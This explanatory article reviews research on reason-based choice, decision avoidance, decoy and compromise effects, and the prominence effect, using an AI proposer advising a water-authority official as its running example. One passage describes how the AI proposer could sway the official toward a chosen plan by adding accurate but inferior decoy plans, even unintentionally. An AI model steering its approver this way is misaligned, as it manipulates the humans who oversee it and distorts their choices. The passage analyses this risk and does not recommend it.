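# Reason-based choice and decision avoidance under difficult tradeoffs

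## What does it mean to choose by reasons rather than by value?

Reason-based choice means choosing by finding a reason that favors one option, rather than adding up the value of each option and taking the highest total. Psychologists and marketing researchers developed the idea from the 1970s onward to explain hard tradeoffs, where each option is better than the other on something that matters. For example, a student might have to choose between a cheap apartment far from campus and an expensive one nearby. Many people look for an argument that would settle the choice. When they find none, they may put it off, leave things as they are or hand the decision to somebody else. The research is relevant to anyone who has to approve something and may later have to explain it, now including people who approve plans that AI systems have drawn up.

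### The value-based account

Most of economics starts from a simpler picture, in which each option has a total value for the chooser, who takes the option with the highest total. If apartments differ in rent and distance, the chooser scores each apartment on both, multiplies each score by the weight given to that attribute, and adds the results. When outcomes are uncertain, the chooser multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds those products. *Why Rational Choice Theory Should Not Be the Standard for Good Decisions*, published in Behavioral Scientist, gives the example of a beach trip worth 100 in sunshine and 10 in rain, with an 80% chance of sunshine. The trip's expected utility is 80 plus 2, or 82, and the chooser goes if no other option scores higher.

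Much of the later dispute is about two consequences of choosing by value. The first is that wording should not affect the choice, because a set of outcomes has the same total value whether someone describes it as gains or as losses.

Second, an irrelevant extra option should not matter either. Suppose a shopper picks x from a shelf that holds x, y and z. Then x has the highest total of the three, so the shopper would also pick it if the shelf held only x and y. Since this is true of every shopper who picks x from the full shelf, adding z cannot raise the share of shoppers who take x. Choice theorists call this the regularity condition. Shafir (2003), in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, adds the proviso that the new option must not carry information about the old ones. The condition also covers waiting, which is another option with its own value, so a person who would rather have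 y than wait should not start waiting because x has also become available.

Under the value-based account, people have almost no reason to agonize over a choice. As Shafir points out, a true maximizer can decide easily if the options' total values are far apart, and if they are close together, the choice matters little.

### A water authority with three options

Suppose an AI system proposes two maintenance plans to a water authority, and one official must decide. Plan A brings a benefit of 9 million but carries a 2% chance of a shutdown costing 50 million. The expected cost of the shutdown is 1 million, so the plan's expected net value is 8 million. Plan B brings 6 million with no shutdown risk. The official can also keep the current schedule, which is worth 0.

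On the value-based account, Plan A is better by a fair margin. Plan B would come out ahead only if the chance of a shutdown rose above 6% or its cost rose above 150 million. Plan A leaves the authority 9 million better off in 98% of cases and 41 million worse off in the other 2%. The example assumes that the authority can bear that loss and cares about results on average. If the loss would ruin it, the authority could sensibly count the loss at more than its face value, and Plan B might then have the higher total. Under the example's assumptions, Plan A is the best option, meaning the one that best serves the organization's or the public's own goals, given what is known at the time. It would still have been the best option even if the shutdown happened.

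The official may not see it so clearly. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, separates uncertainty about the consequences of a choice from uncertainty about one's preferences regarding them. The 2% figure expresses the first kind. The official may also be unsure how much an interruption of the water supply should count against 3 million in extra benefit, which an engineer's estimate can't settle. This is decision conflict, in which no option is better on everything and the chooser does not know how to weigh the differences.

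The division of labor in the example comes from Eric Drexler's proposal for organizing advanced AI. His *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems* contrasts a single agent that makes and carries out its own plans with what he calls an "open agency". In an open agency, generative models produce a range of plans on request, other models criticize and compare them, and task-specific agents carry out the selected plan in steps, within budgets and schedules. One capable model could fill several of these roles. In Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans choose among the plans, and AI systems advise them by identifying problems and clarifying tradeoffs. A person who makes this choice, like the official at the water authority, is the approver, who must accept, reject or choose among plans before anyone carries them out, and the AI system is the proposer.

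### Reasons in place of totals

In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) proposed that decision makers often seek and construct reasons to resolve the conflict and justify their choice to themselves and others. On the value-based account, preferences exist before the choice, which reveals them. Shafir's later paper describes people as building their preferences while they decide, because they have no reliable way to value each option. They treat the decision rather like a problem to solve and search for a compelling argument.

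Simonson lists several motives for wanting a reason for a choice. People want to think well of themselves, they expect to feel regret if things go badly, and they see themselves as rational beings who have grounds for what they prefer. They also answer to superiors, spouses and groups, and they tend to absorb these audiences' standards, so they can end up choosing as if they had to justify themselves to others even when the choice is private. Kivetz (1999), in *Advances in Research on Mental Accounting and Reason-Based Choice*, counts every factor and motive that affects a decision as a reason, whether or not the decision maker can recognize it or put it into words.

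The two accounts often predict the same choice. An official who regards "this plan has the highest expected value" as a decisive argument will approve Plan A, as a maximizer would. The accounts differ because an argument for an option can rest on something that does not change any option's total value. If a third option is plainly worse than x but not plainly worse than y, the value of x stays the same, but the chooser gains an argument for x over y, because x clearly beats another option and y does not. Similarly, when two good options are hard to compare, the better one is no less valuable, but the chooser lacks an argument for taking it and has a motive to wait that the value-based account does not recognize. Experiments in which people paid to see further options fit this pattern.

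Kivetz describes experiments he ran with Simonson that conflict more directly with the idea of totals. Respondents chose between pairs of portable computers whose descriptions had gaps, so they could compare the two machines in each pair directly on only one attribute. Of the respondents, 28% preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, compared with the 12.5% expected if people chose by tossing a coin. No set of totals can produce this cycle, since A would need a higher total than itself. In their written explanations, respondents tended to give the shared attribute as their reason.

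The second experiment makes it hard to defend the value-based account by saying that people guessed at the missing figures, and guessed differently in each pair. The researchers replaced the gaps with values near the middle of each range, and a circle appeared again, this time running the other way. Respondents now seemed to favor whichever computer won on two attributes out of three. They apparently held to a rule for deciding more firmly than to any view of the computers. Still, 28% is a minority, so the result supports only the claim that some people choose this way in some settings, not that nobody computes totals.

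### The charge that reasons explain everything

A clever person can find a reason for any choice after it is made. If an official approves Plan A, they can say the reason was money, and if the official approves Plan B, they can say it was safety. A theory that fits both outcomes equally well doesn't explain why the official chose one plan over the other.

Simonson acknowledged that choices were easy to explain afterwards but hard to predict, because most choices admit many justifications and researchers knew little about what makes an argument compelling in a given situation. An explanation based on reasons can also merely restate one based on value. If someone buys a loaf because it tastes good, saying that tasty bread is easier to justify adds nothing to saying that it has higher utility. Asking people about their reasons does not help much either. Kivetz concedes that, in the computer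 experiments, it is hard to tell whether respondents used the missing information to reach a decision or to rationalize one they had already reached.

Simonson replied by narrowing the claim and then making a prediction that could fail. He argued that appealing to reasons is useful when the problem is simple enough for a researcher to list every reason that could support each option, and when the chooser has trouble deciding from weights and values alone. The reasons must also do more than restate the values. Relations among the options meet this last requirement because most choice models treat them as irrelevant.

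Suppose buyers are choosing between two products, one stronger on quality and the other on price, and a third is added that is cheaper still and of lower quality. The product that used to be the cheap one is now a compromise, and a buyer who is unsure which attribute matters more can defend it as combining both. Simonson therefore predicted that it would gain relative to the high-quality product. The usual expectation was that it would lose, because a new product draws customers mainly from its nearest neighbor. Simonson also predicted that the effect would tend to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. The experiments were consistent with both predictions. As Simonson acknowledged, these results are stronger evidence for the theory than its ability to explain reversals that other researchers had already found.

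This seems the right defense, but it has drawbacks. It ties the theory to particular experiments, and later researchers have failed to reproduce some of the field's well-known findings. It also means that the theory predicts best in simple problems with two attributes and three options. A real maintenance plan has dozens of attributes, and nobody could list in advance every argument an official might find persuasive.

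### Ways of not deciding

When no argument prevails, people often do not choose at all. Anderson (2003), in *The psychology of doing nothing*, brought together research from several disciplines and distinguished four forms of decision avoidance:

- **Choice deferral** is postponing a choice or taking none of the options offered.
- **Status quo bias** is a preference for the state of affairs that continues if nobody acts.
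- **Omission bias** is judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. A parent who fears the side effects of a vaccine more than the likelier harm from the disease shows it.
- **Inaction inertia** is passing up a decent opportunity after missing a similar but better one, as when a shopper who missed a half-price sale refuses a 20% discount.

Anderson linked all four in what the review calls a rational-emotional model. Its main components are calculations of cost and benefit, anticipated regret (what a person expects to feel if a choice turns out badly) and the difficulty of selecting. Avoidance can therefore be sensible, as when someone with two poor options has time to keep looking. In *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, Berens and Funke (2020) accordingly split Anderson's first category into deferral, which postpones the decision,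 and refusal, which is a decision to reject every option.

Doing nothing usually preserves the status quo, but not always. *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*, a meta-analysis, gives the example of tenants who never choose an energy supplier. They usually keep the arrangement they moved into, but a supplier on a fixed-term tariff may change the terms without any action from them. At the water authority, an official who does nothing keeps the current schedule if the AI system's plan requires a signature, but lets the new plan begin if it takes effect automatically unless someone objects within ten days. The meta-analysis also counts delegation, or passing the choice to another person, as a separate form of avoidance.

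### The defensible option and the best one

Kivetz observes that consumers can make the reason itself the target of their choice, "choosing the most defensible reason rather than the best option". Defensibility is how easily they can justify a choice to people who may later question it, whether or not it was the best one.

Choosing by reasons and choosing by value often lead to the same decision. If one option is better in every respect, both favor it. The same is true when the people who later question the decision share the chooser's goals, have the same information and judge the decision by what the chooser could have known. An official who reports to such a board can approve Plan A and show the board the calculations behind it.

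Simonson argues that people are usually less sure of others' preferences than of their own, which makes it risky to defend a decision by explaining how one weighed the attributes. It is safer to give an argument that reads as a plain fact and holds whatever the listener values, such as "Plan B cannot cause a shutdown." "Plan A is worth 2 million more on average" persuades only a listener who accepts the 2%, the 50 million and the practice of averaging. People also often judge a decision without knowing the reasons behind it. Everyone can see the 50 million cost after a shutdown, but nobody sees the 3 million that the authority forgoes if the official approves Plan B.

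A preference for the defensible plan can therefore be costly without looking like a mistake. An authority that faced this choice fifty times and took Plan B every time would give up 150 million in benefits to avoid, on average, one shutdown costing 50 million. The official may also be tempted to keep the current schedule, even though it is worse than Plan B on the stated figures. Shafir notes that departing from the status quo typically takes more justification than keeping it.

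Approvers still have reason to consider how well they can defend a plan, because a proposal that nobody can explain may hide an error or something worse. Drexler remarks that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". An approver who applies that rule strictly will also reject some sound plans whose merits take forty pages to explain.

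## Can adding a worse option make another option easier to defend?

Adding an option that almost nobody wants can raise the share of people who choose a different one. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this in 1982, and marketing researchers call it the attraction effect. The extra option, called a decoy, is worse than one existing option (the target) but not clearly worse than the other (the competitor).

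*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports a clear case with gambles. Some participants chose between X and Y, while others chose from X, Y and a decoy.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Share when two are offered | Share when three are offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (target) | 28% | $516 | 14% | 28% |
| Y (competitor) | 73% | $197 | 86% | 71% |
| Decoy | 23% | $507 | not offered | 2% |

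X and Y both pay about $144 on average. The decoy has a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than X, but a bigger prize than Y. Hardly anyone chose the decoy, but X's share doubled when it was added.

This result violates the regularity condition, under which adding an option cannot raise another option's share. Since 28% chose X from three options, at least 28% should have chosen it from two, but only 14% did. The two groups contained different people, so the result doesn't show that any individual chose inconsistently. However, the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance.

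In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. Simonson showed this with apartments, telling one group about a third apartment that was no longer available.

| Apartment | Distance | Condition rating | Share when two are described | Share when three are described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 11 miles | 90 | 50% | 34% |
| Middle | 6 miles | 75 | 50% | 66% |
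| Near (unavailable) | 1 mile | 60 | not described | could not be chosen |

The near apartment beats both of the others on distance, so it is not a decoy in the earlier sense. It only changes the 6-mile apartment from the closer of two to the middle of three. The third option is usually available and takes some buyers, so researchers check whether the middle option gains buyers relative to the other original option. Such a gain conflicts with the idea that each option has a fixed total value, though it does not always violate regularity.

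### Simonson's experiments

Simonson's 1989 paper is the main evidence linking either effect to defensibility. In its largest study, 372 marketing students at three universities imagined shopping for themselves and chose from 12 sets of products. The sets of beers and cars tested the attraction effect, while those of televisions, apartments, calculators, calculator batteries and mouthwashes tested the compromise effect.

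One group was promised confidentiality and left their names off the questionnaire. The other group read that a booklet would list everyone's choices by last name, that the class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify them. They also had to initial each page. The pressure was still mild. On a scale from 0 to 10, these students rated their expectation of having to justify their choices at 4.2 on average, compared with 2.2 in the confidential group.

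The attraction effect appeared both in the confidential group and among students who expected evaluation. A $1.90 beer with a quality rating of 65 took 31% of choices against a $2.80 beer rated 75. Its share rose to 43% when the set also included a decoy, a $2.20 beer rated 65, and fell to 19% when the decoy was instead a worse deal than the $2.80 beer. Across the two beers and two cars, a product's share was higher when the decoy favored it than when the decoy favored its rival. The difference was about 24 percentage points in the confidential group and 41 points among students who expected evaluation.

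The cheap beer was a partial exception. When a decoy favored it, 44% of the students who expected evaluation chose it, compared with 42% of the others. When a decoy favored the better beer, 87% and 67% chose that one. Simonson suspected that students thought their classmates would approve of the better beer. If so, what people think their audience likes can matter more than the reason a decoy gives them to choose an option.

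The prediction about evaluation had weaker support for the compromise effect. Products gained an average of 17.5 points from being in the middle, and nine of 11 comparisons were statistically significant. But the gain was only 2.6 points larger among students who expected evaluation, a difference that could be due to chance. A pilot study with 147 students had found the predicted difference. A separate analysis of students at Simonson's own university, where the instructions had worked best, also found it, but this is weak evidence because the campus was singled out after the fact.

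Another study by Simonson may explain the difference between the two effects. He asked 100 psychology students to predict how a marketing class would react to particular choices, and adjusted their ratings for how appealing each product was without the third option. The students expected a product that beat a decoy to be easier to justify and less likely to attract criticism. They also expected a middle product to attract less criticism, but not to be easier to justify, which makes sense because a middle option isn't the best at anything. Some students called people who habitually choose the middle option "wishy washy", although 65 of the 100 said they would sooner criticize someone who tended to avoid it.

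Finally, 21 graduate students thought aloud while choosing. One, who had rated distance far above variety in a supermarket, first picked the nearest store. The student then noticed that a more distant store had more items than a third store and was half a mile closer than it, and switched to the more distant one, although that comparison had no bearing on the nearest store. Students who chose the target without first naming one attribute as more important tended to talk longer and to mention that the decision was hard. Simonson concluded that people use the decoy to break a tie after weighing the attributes has failed, rather than to avoid the effort of weighing them.

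### The dispute over replication

The doubling in the first table occurred only when participants read the chances as numbers. When Frederick and colleagues showed other participants the same chances as the shaded part of a wheel, 24% chose X without the decoy and 26% chose it with the decoy.

In 19 of the 38 studies, participants could see or taste at least one attribute, or knew it from a brand or a film title. For example, some people chose between an apple and an orange, with or without a moldy orange beside them. None of the 19 produced an attraction effect, and sometimes the decoy seemed to make people less likely to choose the option it resembled. Adding a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water cut the share choosing Volvic from 70% to 52%. By contrast, four of the five tests that used only numbers produced a significant attraction effect.

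Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 kinds of product. Only 11 yielded a reliable effect, fewer than expected given the studies' statistical power. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions again made the effect smaller. Both papers are about the attraction effect and have little bearing on the compromise effect.

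In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson replied that the failures were unsurprising because a decoy has little influence when people care strongly about something else in the choice or are unlikely to notice that one option beats another. Someone who dislikes oranges, for example, will not take one just because a moldy orange is nearby. But this does not explain the wheel results well. Almost nobody who saw the wheels picked the decoy, and participants in a follow-up study judged the chances accurately from the picture. People apparently saw that the decoy was worse, and it still did not influence their choice.

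One possible explanation is that people need to perceive an attribute as an amount. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) distinguishes visual attributes that form a scale, such as a bottle's volume, from those that do not, such as its color. This distinction could explain the results with fruit, but it doesn't seem to explain those with wheels, because a wheel's shaded area is also an amount.

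The largest recent experiment found more support for the effect. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 2,293 people in the United States, after a journal had accepted their plan. They showed six products as tables or bar graphs, in two layouts and six orders, and randomly varied which product the decoy favored. The effect was significant in 23 of the 24 combinations, and people often chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor. It was weaker with bar graphs and when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. For the three products with newly invented figures, only 11 of the 24 combinations reached significance, partly because each had fewer observations. Seeing a drink's ratings in a bar graph is also very different from tasting it, so these results are compatible with most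 of the earlier failures.

Evidence from real purchases points to a small effect at most. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analyzed 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They took prices from receipts, used drinkers' ratings from an app to measure quality, and inferred which wines were on the shelf from what other customers bought at the same store that day. When one of two popular wines was both cheaper and better than the average of the other wines on sale, its share against its rival rose by roughly one percentage point. The shift was much smaller among frequent wine buyers. The wines were not randomly assigned to stores, so other differences between stores may have contributed. Devine and colleagues also cite a large field experiment on a flight-booking site, in which Rafai and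 colleagues found no attraction effect among recommended flights.

The attraction effect is well supported when people compare a few options described by a few numbers. Outside that setting, the evidence mostly supports a small effect or none.

### Justification or comparison?

Simonson argues that a decoy gives people a reason to choose the option that beats it. Other explanations rely only on how people compare amounts. Frederick and colleagues use three cars to illustrate one of these, called trade-off contrast. Going from the first car to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, while going from the second to the third costs $7,000, which makes the second look like good value. People can't work out such rates from photographs, so this explanation fits the failures to find the effect when options are shown as pictures.

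Another proposal is that a decoy widens the range of the attribute on which the target is weak, which makes the target's shortfall look smaller. In the first table, the decoy's 23% chance of winning would make the gap between 28% and 73% seem less serious. In *The attraction effect and its explanations*, Castillo (2017) found a smaller attraction effect than earlier work had, and found that people gave more weight to an attribute when its range widened. In the table, giving more weight to the chance of winning would hurt X.

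A third family of models assumes that people compare options in pairs and pay most attention to similar pairs. Because the target and decoy are similar, the target's win over the decoy counts heavily. Hasan and colleagues point out that such models could be extended to give extra attention to neighboring options, which would explain why the effect weakened when the competitor was between the target and the decoy. They also list reports of the attraction effect in hummingbirds, honeybees and slime molds, which don't have to justify their choices to others.

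Justification is therefore probably not necessary for the effect. The results with wheels are also a problem for the justification account, because "X beats the decoy on both counts" is just as good an argument when the chances appear as pictures. The best evidence for the account is still the larger attraction effect among students who expected to be evaluated, which a pure comparison model doesn't explain. That evidence comes mainly from student samples in the 1980s. *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* (Connolly, Reb and Kausel, 2013) returned to the subject, but a 2020 replication had mixed results.

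Experiments on decision conflict offer some further support. In *Motivational Compatibility and Choice Conflict*, Levav, Kivetz and Cho (2010) had participants write about either their hopes or their duties, then choose among products whose attributes did or did not suit that frame of mind. Someone thinking about duties, for example, might see laptops that differed in weight and warranty. When both attributes suited the frame of mind, the choice was harder and the attraction and compromise effects were larger. The researchers interpret this as evidence that conflict makes people look for a reason. But the first experiment divided 200 people among 12 conditions, or about 17 in each. A comparison model could also explain the larger effects if it gave a decoy more influence when the main options are closely matched.

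Most plausibly, comparison produces the basic effect, and expecting to explain the choice to others sometimes enlarges it. The two can work together because a comparison that makes an option look good also gives the chooser a reason to offer later.

### A weak third plan

At the water authority, Plan A brings 9 million with a 2% chance of a shutdown, and Plan B brings 6 million with no chance of one. Suppose the AI system adds Plan C, which brings 5 million with a 1% chance of a shutdown. Plan C is worse than Plan B on both counts but safer than Plan A. The official can now truthfully defend Plan B by saying that it beats Plan C on both counts, although this doesn't show whether Plan B is better than Plan A.

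A different third plan, with a benefit of 7 million and a 3% chance of a shutdown, would make Plan A look better instead, because Plan A would beat it on both counts. A bolder plan, with a benefit of 11 million and an 8% chance of a shutdown, might also help Plan A by making it the middle option. The proposer could therefore influence the choice in either direction using only accurate figures. It could even do so unintentionally, by generating only one version of Plan A but several inferior variants of Plan B, which would act as decoys. In the wine data, the preference for a wine grew with the proportion of other wines that it beat.

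None of these experiments involved officials approving plans, and an official who is confident that Plan A is better may not be influenced by a decoy at all. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) note that researchers have shown the effect mainly in people who were close to indifferent, for whom the choice matters least. But the official can be unsure how to weigh a shutdown against money even when Plan A is clearly better on the stated figures. Full maintenance plans also differ in so many ways that one is rarely better than another in every respect. When a summary reduces each plan to its benefit and shutdown risk, one plan can more easily be better on both, and the choice takes the numerical form in which decoys have worked most reliably.

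## Why does one attribute often settle a choice between conflicting goals?

Even without a decoy, "Plan B is safer" may be enough of an argument for the official at the water authority if people regard safety as more important than money. Psychologists call the attribute that people regard as most important the "prominent attribute." In the prominence effect, people give that attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they work out how much of one attribute would make up for another.

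Researchers can't detect the effect from choices alone, because someone who always buys the safest car may care a great deal about safety. They also need a second measure of the same person's values, usually a matching task, in which the person fills in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. Later, the person chooses between the two. If both tasks measure the same preference, choices should split about evenly.

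### Choosing between options that are tied

The psychologist Paul Slovic reported the first experiments of this kind in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (1974), published as a journal article in 1975. In one problem, students compared two gift packages, one with $10 in cash and a coupon book worth $32, and the other with $20 in cash and a coupon book worth $18. Slovic left out one of the four figures, and each student filled in a value that made the packages equally attractive. After an unrelated task, the students chose between the packages they had just matched. A week later, they divided 100 points between cash and coupons to show how important each was. Eighty-eight percent had chosen the package that was better on the attribute they rated higher.

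About 100 students chose between the options in ten such pairs, including routes to work, car tires and job applicants. On average, 78% chose the option that was better on their more important attribute. The lowest figure was 64%, for athletes described by their chin-ups and sit-ups, which students rated as almost equally important. When the students chose again a week later, 80% of their choices were the same, so few of them can have been choosing at random.

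Another of Slovic's experiments reduces the worry that the students remembered their earlier answers. In it, 41 students matched two baseball players in value, then ranked them three weeks later and again a week after that, among many other judgments. Twenty-two ranked the player with the higher batting average first both times, while six ranked the one with more home runs first both times. Random ranking would have produced about ten of each.

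These results conflict with a basic assumption of the value-based account: equivalent ways of asking for a preference should produce the same ranking of the options, just as two accurate methods of weighing should agree on which of two objects is heavier. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) call this assumption procedure invariance in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*.

### A weight that depends on the task

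The contingent weighting model keeps the idea that people weigh attributes and add up the results, but lets the weights change with the task. In its simplest form, with two attributes:

Value of an option = P × (score on the prominent attribute) + S × (score on the other attribute)

P and S are the weights of the two attributes. The prominence effect means that their ratio is higher in choice than in matching:

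P ÷ S in choice > P ÷ S in matching

For the water authority's plans, let R be the ratio P ÷ S, measured as how many millions the official would give up to lower the chance of a shutdown by one percentage point. Plan A has a benefit of 9 million and a 2% risk of a shutdown, so it is worth 9 − 2R million. Plan B has no risk and is worth 6 million. Plan A is therefore better if R is below 1.5, and Plan B is better if R is above 1.5.

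A shutdown costs 50 million, so each percentage point of risk costs 0.5 million on average. If the official uses that figure for R, the cost per point, in a matching task that asks what benefit would make Plan A as good as Plan B, the official would write 7 million, because 7 − 2 × 0.5 equals Plan B's 6. Plan A actually brings 9 million, so the matching task implies that the official prefers it. But if R rises to 2 million when the official has to choose, Plan A is worth only 9 − 2 × 2 = 5 million, and the official picks Plan B.

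However, the experiments offer people the matched version of Plan A, which has a benefit of 7 million. The official rejects that version if R is above 0.5, but rejects the real Plan A only if R is above 1.5. An official whose R rose from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore show the prominence effect in an experiment and still approve Plan A at work.

When two options are equally good overall, people lose nothing by choosing the one that is better on the more important attribute. Slovic suggested that people would also choose this way when the other option was better overall, but he said that this went beyond his data. People might look for a justification only when nothing else settles the choice.

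### Why choosing favors the prominent attribute

Slovic's explanation was that choosing the option that is better on the most important attribute is easy to justify to oneself and to others. He supported this with an experiment that involved no matching figures. He asked 11 colleagues to choose between two typists, one faster and one who produced better-looking work, and told them to assume that these advantages exactly offset each other. Ten chose the typist whose work looked better. One explained that people who saw the work would notice its quality but "will not know the speed with which it was produced."

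In follow-up interviews with six more employees, one refused to choose and suggested tossing a coin, while the other five chose quality. One of the five kept finding other advantages for the neater typist, such as intelligence and imagination. When the interviewer insisted that the two typists were still equal, she chose the same one and recalled employers telling her that the finished product was what people saw. These comments fit the explanation that people choose the option they can more easily defend, though the employees may also have come up with these reasons after choosing.

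The second explanation is that different tasks require different kinds of answers. To choose, people only have to pick an option, which they can do with a simple rule such as "take the safer one." To match options, they have to give a number, which requires some rate of exchange between the attributes. Fischer and Hawkins (1993) tested this idea with several tasks in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*. People favored the prominent attribute more when they chose or judged which option they preferred and how strongly than when they matched options or named a cash value for them. Ratings fell in between. This explanation doesn't assume that people have an audience or want to justify their answers.

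But Selart (1994), in *Preference Reversals in Judgment and Choice*, found the effect in ratings as well as choices in most of the experiments. This is a problem for the second explanation, because ratings are numbers too. Selart thought it more likely that people simplify or rearrange a problem as they work on it, for instance by playing down the weak points of the option they are coming to favor. The employee who kept adding to the neater typist's merits seems to have done something similar. Selart found no single version of this idea that explained all the results.

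*Goal-based construction of preferences* (Fischer, Carmon and colleagues, 1999) offers a third proposal, that the weight people give the prominent attribute depends on the purpose of the task. People who are choosing try to tell the options apart, and the prominent attribute is an obvious place to look for a difference, whereas people who are matching try to make the options equal, which draws their attention to both attributes. The proposal makes a distinctive prediction about tasks in which people make repeated choices until the researcher finds the point where they are indifferent. Each step is a choice, but the aim is to equate the options, so the prominent attribute should get less weight than in an ordinary choice. Three studies with this and other tasks strongly supported the proposal.

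The purpose of the task probably explains the widest range of results. Defensibility may also matter, since a difference on the most important attribute both separates the options and gives the chooser a reason to justify the choice. But none of these experiments shows that the effect occurs only when people expect others to question their choice.

### Safer treatments at a higher price

*The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) is the closest large study to the water authority's problem. In this preregistered survey, 1,217 adults in Sweden imagined deciding between medical treatments. In one scenario, about 1,000 cancer patients would die within a year without treatment. Two treatments would each give them 10 to 15 years, but one killed 1% of patients during treatment and the other killed nobody. The riskier treatment cost 1 million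 Swedish kronor per patient. Participants filled in the cost at which the safe treatment would be equally attractive.

The other scenario described roughly 300 people bedridden and in severe pain with a herniated spinal disk. One treatment paralyzed 2% of patients from the waist down, and the other paralyzed nobody. After some unrelated questions, participants saw both scenarios again with their own figures filled in and chose a treatment in each.

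The researchers repeated the survey with members of an international society for people who work on setting priorities in health care. Most of the 126 who finished it had experience of this work as researchers, policy makers or clinicians.

| Group | Scenario | People with usable answers | Share choosing the safer treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish public | Cancer | 660 | 90% |
| Swedish public | Spinal disk | 844 | 94% |
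| Experts | Cancer | 107 | 81% |
| Experts | Spinal disk | 113 | 86% |

Overall, the public chose the safer treatment in 92% of choices and the experts in 84%, although all of them had earlier given figures that made the treatments equal. Training or experience may help a little, since the experts chose the safer treatment less often. But experts who had worked on priority setting chose it about as often as the experts overall.

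The 92% describes only Swedes who gave a usable price. Persson and colleagues excluded anyone who did not give the safer treatment a higher cost than the riskier one. This removed 46% of the public in the cancer scenario and 31% in the other, compared with 15% and 10% of the experts who finished. The exclusion makes sense, because choosing the safer treatment is not inconsistent if it costs no more than the riskier one. The researchers think most of the people excluded were protesting against putting a price on health.

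The safer treatment also eliminated the risk in both scenarios. Zhang and Slovic had earlier found that avoiding harm altogether is a powerful reason for choosing an option, so some of the effect may come from the appeal of zero harm, which Plan B also has. Persson and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might be weaker if people compared a 1% risk with a 2% risk.

The study's most important limit is that it shows how common the effect is but not how large. Someone who set the safe treatment's cost at 1.2 million kronor and would have abandoned it at 1.21 million counts the same as someone who would have paid 5 million. The researchers suggest raising the cost until people switch and predict the rise would be substantial, but they did not test this.

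### Could the matching answers be wrong?

All of this assumes that the matching task captured what people thought. Suppose a participant would really accept a cost of 1.5 million for the safe treatment, but sees 1 million in the next column, adjusts upward too little and writes 1.2 million. At that price, the safe treatment costs less than the participant would accept, so choosing it is consistent with their preferences. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) raise this possibility about their own experiments, which used a similar method.

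There is evidence that matching can go wrong in this direction. In Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, 80 business students evaluated ski trips for an imaginary company. Bar graphs showed how much the company valued price, slope quality and other attributes, so the researchers could compare the students' answers with the right ones. When choosing, the students gave the most important attribute slightly too little weight, though the difference could have been due to chance. When matching, they gave 46% too much weight to the attribute they were filling in. In a second experiment with 60 students and more complicated values, the excess weight was 23%.

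The attribute they filled in was also the most important one, so its importance may have contributed to the excess. But the prominence effect implies that people should give too much weight to the most important attribute when choosing, not when matching. If the participants in the Swedish study also gave too much weight to the attribute they filled in, cost, they would have set the price of safety too low.

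Persson and colleagues cannot rule this out but consider it unlikely, partly because the experts had experience with both tasks. Slovic's experiment with the typists is better evidence against it because nobody had to supply a figure, but only a handful of people took part. The gap between the two tasks is well established, but it is still unclear how much of it comes from a distortion in choosing and how much from a distortion in matching.

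The ski-trip experiments also suggest that people who already know what weights to apply can choose without exaggerating the prominent attribute. This is one argument for fixing weights before anyone sees the plans. The students were applying a company's values, with the graphs in view and a bonus for accuracy, whereas people judging the Swedish scenarios had no such graph for patients' lives.

### Tests with lives on both sides

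Erlandsson and colleagues studied tradeoffs involving lives instead of money. Their participants compared medical projects that helped different people, and usually filled in how many patients one project would have to treat to be as attractive as the other. Swedish students chose between the projects about a month after this matching task, while online workers in the United States chose right afterward.

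In one dilemma, one project carried a small risk of a deadly side effect. Among American participants whose matching answers favored patients treated without that risk, 59% then chose the safe project, even though it helped fewer people. That is a majority, but far below the figures from the Swedish study. One plausible reason is that people disregard money more easily than patients. If so, the effect should be strongest when the competing attribute seems almost improper to mention, as cost often does beside a risk of death.

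Another dilemma shows that people can also choose matching answers because they look acceptable. In the two samples, 88% and 95% of participants valued male and female patients equally when matching. When forced to choose between tied projects, 85% and 82% chose the one that helped women. Erlandsson and colleagues suspect that people give the most easily defended answer each task allows, which is equality in matching and helping women rather than men in a forced choice.

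The researchers also expected people to favor patients who would certainly die without treatment. In the first sample, 79% chose the project that helped such patients, but only 46% did in the second. The prominent attribute is therefore harder to predict than it seems. Slovic avoided this problem in his main experiment by asking people which attribute they thought was more important.

### Security and mass atrocities

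In his 1974 report, Slovic imagined a government choosing between an alliance that was better for trade and one that was better for defense. If the two seemed about equal, he expected it to choose defense with a probability of 0.7 or 0.8. He later applied the prominence effect to governments that fail to stop mass killing abroad. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Prominence Effect*, a web page that directs readers to his work, American leaders describe preventing genocide as a core national interest, yet the United States has often done nothing when intervention seemed to conflict with its security or economic interests. The page cites the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people in Sudan and in Syria.

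The evidence for this is much weaker than the experimental evidence. It includes the officials' choices but no matching task, so nobody knows how much added danger they would have accepted, on reflection, to save a given number of lives. They may have valued foreign lives less than they said, or doubted that military action would save any. Arithmetic of Compassion concedes that the role of the effect is hard to assess because such deliberations are classified. At present, the argument is little more than a reasonable hypothesis about why stated values and decisions diverge.

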